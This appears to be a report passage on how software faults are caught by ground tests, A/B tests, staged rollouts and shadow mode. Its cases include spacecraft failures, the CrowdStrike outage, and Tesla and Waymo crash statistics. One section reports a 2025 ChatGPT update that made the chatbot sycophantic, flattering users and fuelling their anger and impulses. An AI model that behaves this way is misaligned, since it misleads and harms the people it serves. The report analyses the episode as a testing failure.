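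The timer failure led engineers to review other parts of the flight while the capsule was in orbit, and they found a more dangerous fault. Before re-entry, Starliner drops its service module, which carries thrusters. The thruster controller needed a different table of thrusters and valves after separation, but the software contained only the table for the attached module. With the wrong table, the module could have struck the crew capsule and damaged its heat shield.

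According to SpaceNews' *Starliner in orbit*, the requirement for the missing table was left out of the documents that defined the controller's connections. Boeing tested this software while the real controller was away at an engine test, and the program used in its place did not reveal the omission. The controller was back in the laboratory by the time of the flight. Engineers ran the sequence on it, found the problem, and sent corrected software to Starliner about three hours before landing.

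Ground tests could have caught both faults, as Mulholland said in hindsight. NASA similarly found that Boeing's quality checks had numerous chances to uncover the defects (Via Satellite, 2020). Spaceflight Now's *Boeing making progress on Starliner software for test flight in March* describes Boeing's later plan for a simulation lasting several days, with flight hardware and the final software, so length alone did not make such a test impractical. Of the final review's 80 recommendations, 21 concerned testing and simulation, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020).

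A laboratory test might not have revealed Starliner's communication problem. The capsule had trouble locking onto relay satellites 37 times, all but one of them over northern Europe and Russia. NASA traced the problem to radio interference, which testers could have simulated only if they had known about it.

### Hakuto-R: a cliff on the new route

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft, Hakuto-R Mission 1, on the Moon on 26 April 2023. Flight data showed that the lander slowed to less than one metre per second, as planned, but while it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface (ispace, 2023). Its software had estimated the altitude as zero. The lander continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

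Earlier in the descent, the lander had flown over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres. Its altimeter correctly reported the sudden increase in height. The reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than the designers had allowed for, so the software rejected the altimeter's data from then on. SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* quotes the company's explanation that this filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the sensor broke.

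ispace had simulated the landing, but without the terrain along the route, according to Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused by a crater*. Digital Trends adds that ispace had switched to a landing site it thought would interest scientists more, and had not prepared adequately for the ground on the way there. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the crater as Atlas, and the jump in the altimeter's reading matched the crater's depth. Engineers could have put the shape of this known crater into their simulator and flown the new route over it, which would very probably have caught the fault.

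Schiaparelli failed after its software accepted an absurd altitude, and the inquiry recommended rejecting altitudes that change impossibly fast. Hakuto-R had roughly that kind of check, and failed after it rejected a correct reading. Such a check depends on how well its designers know which sudden changes can really happen, so it needs testing against unusual but genuine readings as well as faulty ones.

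### What kind of test was missing?

| Flight | Main cause | What the ground tests left out | A feasible test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent, 1999 | Rare timing | The order of events that caused the deadlock | Model checking of the new code |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Conditions outside the model | Violent parachute motion, and the sensor's behaviour beyond its limit | Running the sensor beyond its limit and timing the flag |
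| Starliner, 2019 | Tests in separate pieces | The step from launch to orbit, and the real thruster controller | A continuous run with flight hardware |
| Hakuto-R, 2023 | A changed mission | The terrain on the new route | A simulated landing over that terrain |

Running more of the same tests could have helped only with Remote Agent, and only on testbeds where the timing that caused its failure could occur. The tests for the other three flights did not cover what went wrong.

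A changed mission is easier to deal with because the team knows about the change. Many of Remote Agent's planner tests lost their value when the scenario shrank from six days to two, but the engineers designed new tests for the new schedule and found two bugs. Hakuto-R's team also knew that its destination had moved, but mistakenly treated the old simulations as good enough for a route over different terrain.

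The categories overlap. Hakuto-R's cliff was also a condition outside the model, and Schiaparelli's sensor had a problem at the boundary between two organisations, much like Starliner's thruster controller. Schiaparelli's main contractor had written the sensor's mathematical model, and investigators thought the supplier should have written or at least confirmed it.

The right test is easy to design once a fault is known, so it is fairer to ask whether an ordinary rule would have prescribed the test in advance. Under the rule "test as you fly", engineers would have run a continuous Starliner test with the real controller and simulated Hakuto-R on the route it would take, without having to guess either fault. A rule to test each sensor outside its normal range would have covered Schiaparelli. Remote Agent is a harder case because the engineers did run flight-like scenarios on flight-like hardware.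 They needed a method that deliberately tries different timings, and such methods were still largely experimental in 1999.

### The landings nobody investigates

These four cases do not show how often ground tests miss something important, because people chose them for study after something went wrong. People investigate failures, but a successful mission may have the same kinds of mistake without anyone looking for them. Tolker-Nielsen argues that if the sensor's flag on Schiaparelli had lasted 15 milliseconds, the lander would probably have touched down safely and the other root causes would probably never have come to light. The poor parachute model would then have seemed proven and ready for the next mission.

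Investigators also found a sign error in the part of Schiaparelli's software that handled out-of-range readings. The error came from an incomplete specification, but tests after the crash showed that it did not affect the outcome. It might have gone unnoticed if the spacecraft had landed safely.

Suppose 100 landers each fly with one serious error in their simulations, and the error destroys five of them. Inquiries into those losses would uncover five errors, all fatal. Someone who read only the inquiries might wrongly conclude that such errors are nearly always fatal, or that the 95 successful landers had accurate simulations.

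Teams do study some successes, so the bias is not complete. Engineers found the gravity error in Curiosity's landing and the unexpected rolling of InSight even though both missions landed safely. Those findings suggest that simulations omit things more often than crashes alone would indicate. But a team with a working rover has less reason to question every component, and sometimes has too little data to do so.

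Case studies of flight failures leave out the failures that ground testing prevented. Remote Agent's testers removed more than 800 bugs on the ground, while its two runs in space exposed the deadlock and the lost message. This comparison favours ground testing, but the share of faults that testing caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many stayed dormant during the roughly 35 hours of flight.

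An inquiry into a flight failure may not find every cause. NASASpaceflight (2026) lists the failure of ten Starliner thrusters in 2019 among the consequences of the timer error. Three thrusters also failed on the next flight, when no such error had occurred. Aerospace America quotes a later judgement that investigations of Starliner's problems had not reached the root causes or had not done enough about them. Because the timer error convincingly explained the first flight's troubles, it may have made a separate weakness in the thrusters easier to overlook.

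## How do companies test software on the people who use it?

A company with a popular app can release a change in the morning and have hundreds of thousands of results by evening, while a spacecraft team may wait years to learn whether a correction works. The app's results come from users running the software, some of whom encounter faults that nobody has found yet. Companies use several procedures to learn from these users while limiting how many of them a fault can harm.

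### Comparing two versions

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of its software or a new one, then compares the results. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the software. If users chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic might pick the new version, and the company couldn't tell whether the software or the users caused the difference.

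The size of the test depends on how rare the failures are and how small a change the company wants to detect. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a standard formula for the number of sessions in each group:

n = 2 · p · (1 − p) · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the average of the two failure rates and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the versions are equally good (the significance level). The 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a true difference of d at 80% (the power).

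Suppose the old version fails in 1 of every 10,000 sessions and the new one in 2. Then p is 0.00015, d is 0.0001, and each group needs about 235,000 sessions. Users of the new version would experience about 47 failures, 24 more than with the old one. The table gives this and other cases for an app with a million sessions a day.

| What the company wants to detect | Sessions on the new version | Time with 1% of sessions | Time with half of sessions | Expected failures on the new version |
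|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 days | 11 hours | 47 (24 extra) |
| A rise from 1 to 1.1 per 10,000 | 16.5 million | 4.5 years | 33 days | 1,800 (165 extra) |
| A rise from 1 to 2 per 10 million | 235 million | 64 years | 15 months | 47 (24 extra) |
| A single failure of a kind that strikes once in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years | 60 days | 3 |

The first three cases also need an equal number of sessions on the old version. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) explains that the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so small changes take many sessions to detect.

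Detecting a doubling of the failure rate exposes users to about 24 extra failures, however rare failures are. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) reaches a related result, that the power of a test for rare events depends on how many of the events it includes and hardly at all on the total number of observations. The 24 extra failures are trivial if each is a wrong song, but no company could justify finishing the test if each is a death.

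The last row is the 3/n rule in reverse. Over 30 million sessions, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure of this kind occurring. On average, three users would experience the failure, or at most one if the company stops the test after the first failure. That single failure reveals the fault only if someone recognises it, and it does not show whether the old version had the same fault.

Companies can detect changes in common behaviour with far smaller tests. In *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026), simulations of newsletter readers suggest that 300 to 400 users per group are enough to detect a 50% increase in the odds of engagement. A company can therefore learn within days that people use a feature more, long before it can learn whether the feature makes a rare failure more common.

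A short test can also mislead engineers because its users may not match the operational distribution. An 11-hour test, for example, leaves out people who use the app only at other times of day. Engineers can also be misled by checking many measures at once. If they check 20 unrelated measures at 5% significance, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed.

### Releasing a change in stages

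A staged rollout limits the damage from faults that appear quickly. The company releases the new version to a small "canary" group, then uses the results to decide whether to move to a larger group or stop. Suppose an update breaks one session in 100 in an app with a million sessions a day, and engineers take an hour to notice. A release to everyone would break about 420 sessions, while a release to 1% would break about four. Four failures in an hour would still stand out if that group normally had about one a day.

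The wait has to be long enough for the fault to appear. A crash at startup shows up in minutes, but a program that slowly fills its memory may run for days before it fails.

With a feature switch, a company ships code with the new behaviour turned off, and each copy of the software checks the company's servers to find out whether to turn it on. Engineers can turn it on for 1% of users and, if something goes wrong, turn it off in minutes. They can't turn it off this way if the fault stops the software from starting or reaching the servers.

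These methods depend on monitoring. Programs can automatically report crashes and delays, but not wrong answers that look right. To find those, companies have to rely on complaints, ratings and abandoned tasks, which come later and are harder to interpret.

Rollback restores the previous version, which prevents new failures but does not undo harm already done. It can be difficult if the new version has saved users' data in a format the old one cannot read.

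### CrowdStrike: an update without stages

CrowdStrike makes security software that monitors computers for attacks and can block suspicious programs without human approval. On 19 July 2024, one of its updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a Microsoft estimate quoted by GeekWire. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines and other organisations that run critical services.

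CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update, but someone still had to start each crashed computer in safe mode and delete the faulty file.

CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company skipped these stages for detection rules, which determine what the program looks for, to respond quickly to new attacks.

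CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. A new type of rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In every earlier test and release, the 21st field contained a wildcard that matched anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules released on 19 July had a specific entry in that field. The program read past the end of its list of values, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

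CrowdStrike cites the success of four earlier releases of such rules as one reason it trusted the new ones. Four successes in a random sample would support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 53%. These four were even weaker evidence because none used the 21st field.

A staged rollout is well suited to catching this kind of fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down, and the company would very probably have noticed within minutes. Crashed computers can't send reports, though, so the monitoring would have had to raise an alarm when computers suddenly stopped reporting.

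CrowdStrike has since made the program check the length of the list before reading it. Engineers now test every field with specific entries, and test each new set of rules instead of only the first of its type. New rules go to a canary group and then to larger and larger "rings" of customers, with a wait at each step. SecurityWeek reports that an executive confirmed the gradual releases in testimony to Congress. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the program can now also detect repeated crashes and put the computer into safe mode by itself. Customers can delay new rules on their most important machines, but those machines then wait longer for protection against a new attack.

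### ChatGPT: a fault that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. The chatbot then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It flattered them, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested an update before releasing it. The update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt the update's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

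A larger A/B test would not have helped. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the update's excessive agreeableness could raise its score, and more data would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal when training the update. Because the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, it was a poor independent check on the training.

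The rollout began gradually on Thursday 24 April but reached all users on Friday, before monitoring had exposed the fault. OpenAI monitored the results over the next two days and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

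OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat it as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to offer some updates first to volunteers. Volunteers at least know they are testing something, although they may differ from ordinary users. OpenAI published these commitments a week after the rollout, too early to show whether they worked.

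### Running software without letting it act

Companies also use shadow mode, as SpaceX did for its rocket-destroying system. In a car, the software receives the real camera images and chooses how to steer and brake, but the computer only records those choices, so a bad one harms nobody. Engineers then compare the choices with what the driver did.

Tesla has used shadow mode on customers' cars. In a letter to California's motor vehicle department, published by Automotive Testing Technology International in 2018, the company says that shadow mode lets it safely compare new features with real driving in many conditions. Tesla also combined shadow mode with a staged rollout when it introduced Enhanced Autopilot. Electrek reported that about 1,000 cars received a working version first, while the rest ran it in shadow mode.

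Shadow mode is good at exposing mistakes that don't depend on what the car does next. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian and the driver brakes, the recording shows the disagreement at once. A large fleet records many such cases. Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019) reports that Tesla was collecting data from 425,000 customers' cars. If each car drove 30 miles a day and its software's choice differed from the driver's once every 1,000 miles, engineers would have more than 12,000 disagreements a day to sort through, including many in which the driver was wrong. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) says companies also use shadow mode to select driving data for training.

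Shadow mode, like a replayed drive, cannot show what would have happened if the software had acted. Suppose a driver stays behind a slow lorry while the software chooses to overtake. A driver in the next lane might have braked, sped up or failed to notice, but the car never pulled out, so the recording cannot show which. Later camera images also show the back of the lorry, although the software would have moved the car into the next lane by then.

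Shadow mode can also hide small errors that build up, because the human driver keeps the car centred. At 20 metres per second, a car steered one degree off course drifts sideways by about 0.35 metres a second. After five seconds it would be 1.7 metres out of place, about half a lane, unless the software corrected the error. The shadow-mode recording shows only a slight difference between the software's steering and the driver's, repeated for five seconds.

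Engineers need simulation to estimate what would have happened if the software had been driving. In *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, Wang (2021) lets a virtual car follow the software's choices and recalculates where the recorded objects would be from its new position. Each virtual car runs for a limited time. In *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017) start from a real scene, estimate what the other drivers intended to do, and simulate their reactions. The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) keeps other vehicles on their recorded paths. This is more realistic until the simulated car does something that should have made them react.

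When a test driver takes over from Waymo's software, the company simulates what would have happened if the driver had not. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) calls the results informative but not definitive. They depend on how well the simulator predicts what people would have done in a situation they never faced.

### Tesla's fleet and its critics

Tesla's customers also use software that does control the car. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver watches the road, ready to take over. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for European regulators, reports that owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with it. FSD's rate of major collisions was 40% to 69% lower, depending on the type of road, than that of Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

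Tesla considers comparisons within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid, because all the cars record data the same way. These comparisons avoid many of the differences between Teslas and other cars. But owners decide when to turn FSD on, and the company acknowledges that its fleet figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

Tesla's FSD can look safer than human drivers if owners use it mostly in easy conditions. Suppose people and FSD crash equally often, once per million miles in easy conditions and four times in hard ones. If 90% of FSD miles are easy, compared with half of manual miles, FSD will average 1.3 crashes per million miles and people 2.5. FSD would then look 48% safer, even though the two are equally safe in the same conditions. Tesla compares driving on the same types of road, which removes part of this bias,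 but the same road is harder to drive at night in a storm. The company could come closer to an A/B test by giving FSD to randomly chosen owners and comparing their crash rate over all their driving, with FSD on or off, with that of other owners.

The figures also measure the software and its driver together. If FSD makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of them, the result is one crash per million miles. If the software becomes ten times better but drivers pay less attention and catch only 90%, the crash rate stays the same. The fleet's record therefore cannot show how FSD would perform alone. (It also covers many software versions, which raises the separate problem of whether old evidence still counts.)

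Tesla's engineers drove about 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributes to FSD. By the 3/n rule, this supports a collision rate below one per 264,000 miles. According to RAND's figures, American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles. The two counts may define crashes differently, but 793,000 miles is too few to show that FSD, even with an engineer ready to intervene, crashes as rarely as those drivers.

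*Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Reuters review in which researchers called figures that Tesla gave to Swedish and Dutch regulators misleading. Senators have also sought proof of Tesla's claim that FSD is ten times safer than humans, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). For major collisions, the safety case shows a tenfold difference only in its most favourable comparison, which is with Teslas driven without active safety features.

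Some former employees distrust the system itself. *Tesla FSD is so good its trainers won’t ride in it* (Weisberger, 2026) reports that seven of nine data labellers interviewed by Reuters would not trust FSD to drive them. Their job included reviewing its mistakes, so they have good evidence of how it fails but not of how often. In *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*, Richman (2026) reports that a manager who oversaw FSD testing in Houston alleges serious, systemic defects in safety oversight. If true, the allegation would weaken confidence in the company's controls, but it would be weak evidence about the crash rate.

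Human supervision does not catch every danger. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was on during a crash that killed a man. One fatal crash cannot show how often such crashes happen, and the system being on does not prove that it caused this one.

### People who never agreed to take part

Owners choose to switch on FSD, but pedestrians crossing in front of their cars haven't agreed to be part of the test. *Tesla's Autonomous Vehicle Testing Makes Everyone a Crash Test Dummy* objects that everyone who leaves home becomes an unwitting test subject, even people who never ride in an automated car. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety in ways that harm other road users.

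In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it moved to the kerb. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) suggests that a human driver would probably have stopped.

Supporters of live testing reply that delaying a safer system also leads to deaths. According to RAND, human drivers in America cause about 11 deaths per billion miles. If an automated system is 20% safer, about two more people die for every billion miles that humans drive in its place. Tesla makes a version of this argument when it tells European regulators that existing rules discourage people from adopting a system with a safety benefit.

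The reply depends on the system being safer, which is what the test is supposed to establish. If the system is 20% more dangerous, the same billion miles would cause two extra deaths. The argument is therefore stronger for expanding a system with a good record than for putting an untried one on the road. Even a safer system may kill some people who would have survived among human drivers and who never agreed to the exchange.

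Ordinary driving also puts pedestrians at risk without their consent, and learners practise on public streets. Society accepts this under rules that public authorities set and enforce. Companies can't ask everyone on a street for permission, so regulators have to decide on the public's behalf. Before a test, they can demand evidence from simulation and shadow mode, limit the number of cars and set conditions for stopping. But they need honest information to do so. California regulators fined Cruise because they concluded it had been less than truthful about the San Francisco crash.

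## What do hundreds of millions of driverless miles show?

Companies that run automated cars in America must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, but they do not have to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, while other companies do not, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Most of the public evidence about driverless cars therefore comes from Waymo's fleet.

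### Waymo's record

Rider-only miles are the miles an automated car covers with no human driver in it. (Despite the name, the car may have no rider either.) By the end of June 2026, Waymo had covered 271.3 million of them: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. It publishes the differences and percentages, from which these counts follow:

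| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against 404 for human drivers, and in crashes with no other vehicle, with 2 against 72. It is much smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169, because software can keep a car from hitting the one in front but has little control over the driver behind.

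Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag opened. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo had stopped at a sign or traffic light. In 24 more, someone hit a Waymo from another direction. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and responsibility seemed mixed or unclear in the other four. The descriptions come from Waymo's own reports, so they may favour the company. Waymo's comparison does not depend on them, because it counts a crash whether or not the Waymo caused it.

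### How the benchmark works

Waymo bases its benchmark on police records of crashes in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways, and divides by the miles people drive on those roads.

The comparison uses crashed vehicles per mile, because a crash between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the police records and both drivers' miles to the total. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look about 70% worse than they are.

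Waymo then adjusts for location, since crashes are more common in dense districts. It divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of its own driving there:

benchmark = Σ w(i) · r(i)

Here w(i) is the share of Waymo's miles in area *i*, and r(i) is the human crash rate in that area. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, so their average is four. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2 crashes per million miles. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day.

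The last adjustment is for crashes that people don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so each reported crash represents about 1.47 crashes (1/0.68). Waymo applies this factor only to its benchmark for injury crashes. Without it, that benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%. If people also fail to report some airbag and serious-injury crashes, whose benchmarks are uncorrected, Waymo's advantage in those categories is larger than it appears.

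### An independent count

A company that chooses its own benchmark can choose one that makes it look good. In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore built a different one. They removed the automated cars' crashes that people would not have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that did not qualify, for example because a person was driving or the car had only run over debris, which left 736. They read the description of each and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymos with no human driver.

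Those Waymos had covered about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, based on 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. For injury crashes alone, it was 81% lower.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which incidents were worth reporting, but they would have to be very wrong for the result to reverse. Driverless Waymos had 372 incidents in the final sample. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, far above the human rate, but most were bumps and scrapes of a kind missing from the human data. For Waymo's rate to match that of human drivers, about 203 of the 372 would have to be worth reporting, more than three times as many as the researchers thought. The researchers also counted every "maybe" against the cars, and the rate falls to 0.5 per million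 miles if only the definite cases are included.

The reports offer some support for these judgements. They record some police involvement in 68% of the incidents the researchers considered reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles, which are compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

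San Francisco is also where the two benchmarks differ most. The table gives injury crashes per million miles, with the IIHS figures for 2021 to 2024 and Waymo's for its whole record:

| City | Human drivers, IIHS | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars, by Waymo's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
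| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is higher than the IIHS figure by about the factor Waymo applies for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, it is five times as high, and much of the difference that this factor doesn't explain probably comes from location. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city during the study and its benchmark gives most weight to the places where they drive.

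Applying the lower IIHS rates to Waymo's newer mileage gives about 373 expected injury crashes for human drivers over 263 million miles in these four cities. Waymo had about 176, which is 53% fewer. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because it leaves out unreported human crashes but includes every alleged injury in a crash with a Waymo. The choice of benchmark can change the reduction from about 80% to about 50%, but Waymo still has fewer injury crashes.

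The IIHS study is not fully independent, since Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. A company would take a serious legal risk by hiding an injury crash from NHTSA, but no comparable rule covers mileage. This is one reason Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require monthly mileage figures from every company.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Three is a small number on which to base a claim of 95% fewer serious crashes, so it needs a margin of error. Statisticians usually treat counts of rare, independent events as following a Poisson distribution. If the average is μ, the chance of exactly *k* events is

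P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

The upper end of a 95% interval is the average at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−μ) · (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025

The solution, μ ≈ 8.8, is the upper end of the range. The lower end is about 0.6, the value at which three or more crashes would happen 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by the human figure of 58 gives 15% and 1%, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

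This interval accounts for chance but not for error in the benchmark of 58 serious crashes for human drivers over the same distance. Three crashes would be compatible with no improvement only if the true human figure were below nine, which would make the benchmark more than six times too high.

The count of three might also be too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the case as unknown if it has not obtained the report. In June 2026 an SUV hit a stationary Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with injuries that Waymo reported to NHTSA as serious (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026)). The total probably leaves out this crash, because Waymo's figures imply only one serious crash in the Phoenix area, presumably a fatal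 one in 2025. Even if five more crashes turned out to be serious, Waymo would still have 86% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Results for single cities provide much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none. In a June update, Waymo (2026) estimated that human drivers would have had 1.2 serious crashes over its first 5.4 million miles there, so an average driver would have had a 30% chance of having none. By the end of June, the estimate for human drivers had risen to about 1.9, which lowers that chance to 15%.

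### Why deaths are harder to judge

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. At RAND's fatality rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance.

At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos in these cities by June 2026. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved an empty Waymo. The second death was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025), its car was turning right and had yielded to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Another car then struck the motorcyclist and drove away. Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO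 crash report* (2025), records the death.

A third death occurred after the period the record covers and outside its five cities. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

A fair comparison has to include the Tempe death, even though the Waymo seems blameless, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

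Waymo has now driven almost as far as the 275 million miles in RAND's test, but that test requires zero deaths. With two fatal crashes, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 6.3 divided by the distance, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. This is about twice RAND's figure of 1.09 for human drivers.

RAND's figure is an imperfect comparison because it counts deaths over all American driving, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes. The IIHS data allow a closer match. In the study's cities, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo had two, a third as many, but the upper bound on its rate, 2.3 per 100 million miles, is still slightly above the human rate.

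More driving could settle the question. If Waymo drove another 271 million miles and had two more fatal crashes, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would drop to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well below 2.2. Waymo would cover that distance in about 16 months at the 4 million miles a week it reported in June.

The few cases available so far don't support assuming that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries. Roughly one in ten of the serious crashes in the human benchmark would be fatal (6 of 58), but two of Waymo's three probably were. With only three crashes, this may be chance. Another possible explanation is that the software prevents the crashes it can influence but not those in which somebody else drives into the car at high speed, which could be deadlier than average.

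Waymo also points to a study that reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulator's accuracy.

### Tesla's 380,000 miles, and then 10 million

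Tesla also runs robotaxis but has released much less information about them. In July 2026 its head of AI said the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

Suppose "notable" covers every crash that injures someone. By the 3/n rule, 380,000 clean miles support an upper bound of

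3 / 0.38 million ≈ 7.9 injury crashes per million miles

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so Tesla's cars could have injury crashes at twice the human rate and still have produced this record. Over the same distance, an average human driver would be expected to have about 1.4 injury crashes and would have a 24% chance of having none. Tesla would have needed about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to bring the upper bound on its crash rate down to the human rate.

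The calculation is also generous because Tesla did not define "notable". A company that decides after each incident whether it was notable can keep the count at zero regardless of how its cars perform. Outsiders can't easily check, because Tesla redacts the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA. Understanding AI found that Tesla had reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. That is mildly reassuring, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate without the mileage for those months.

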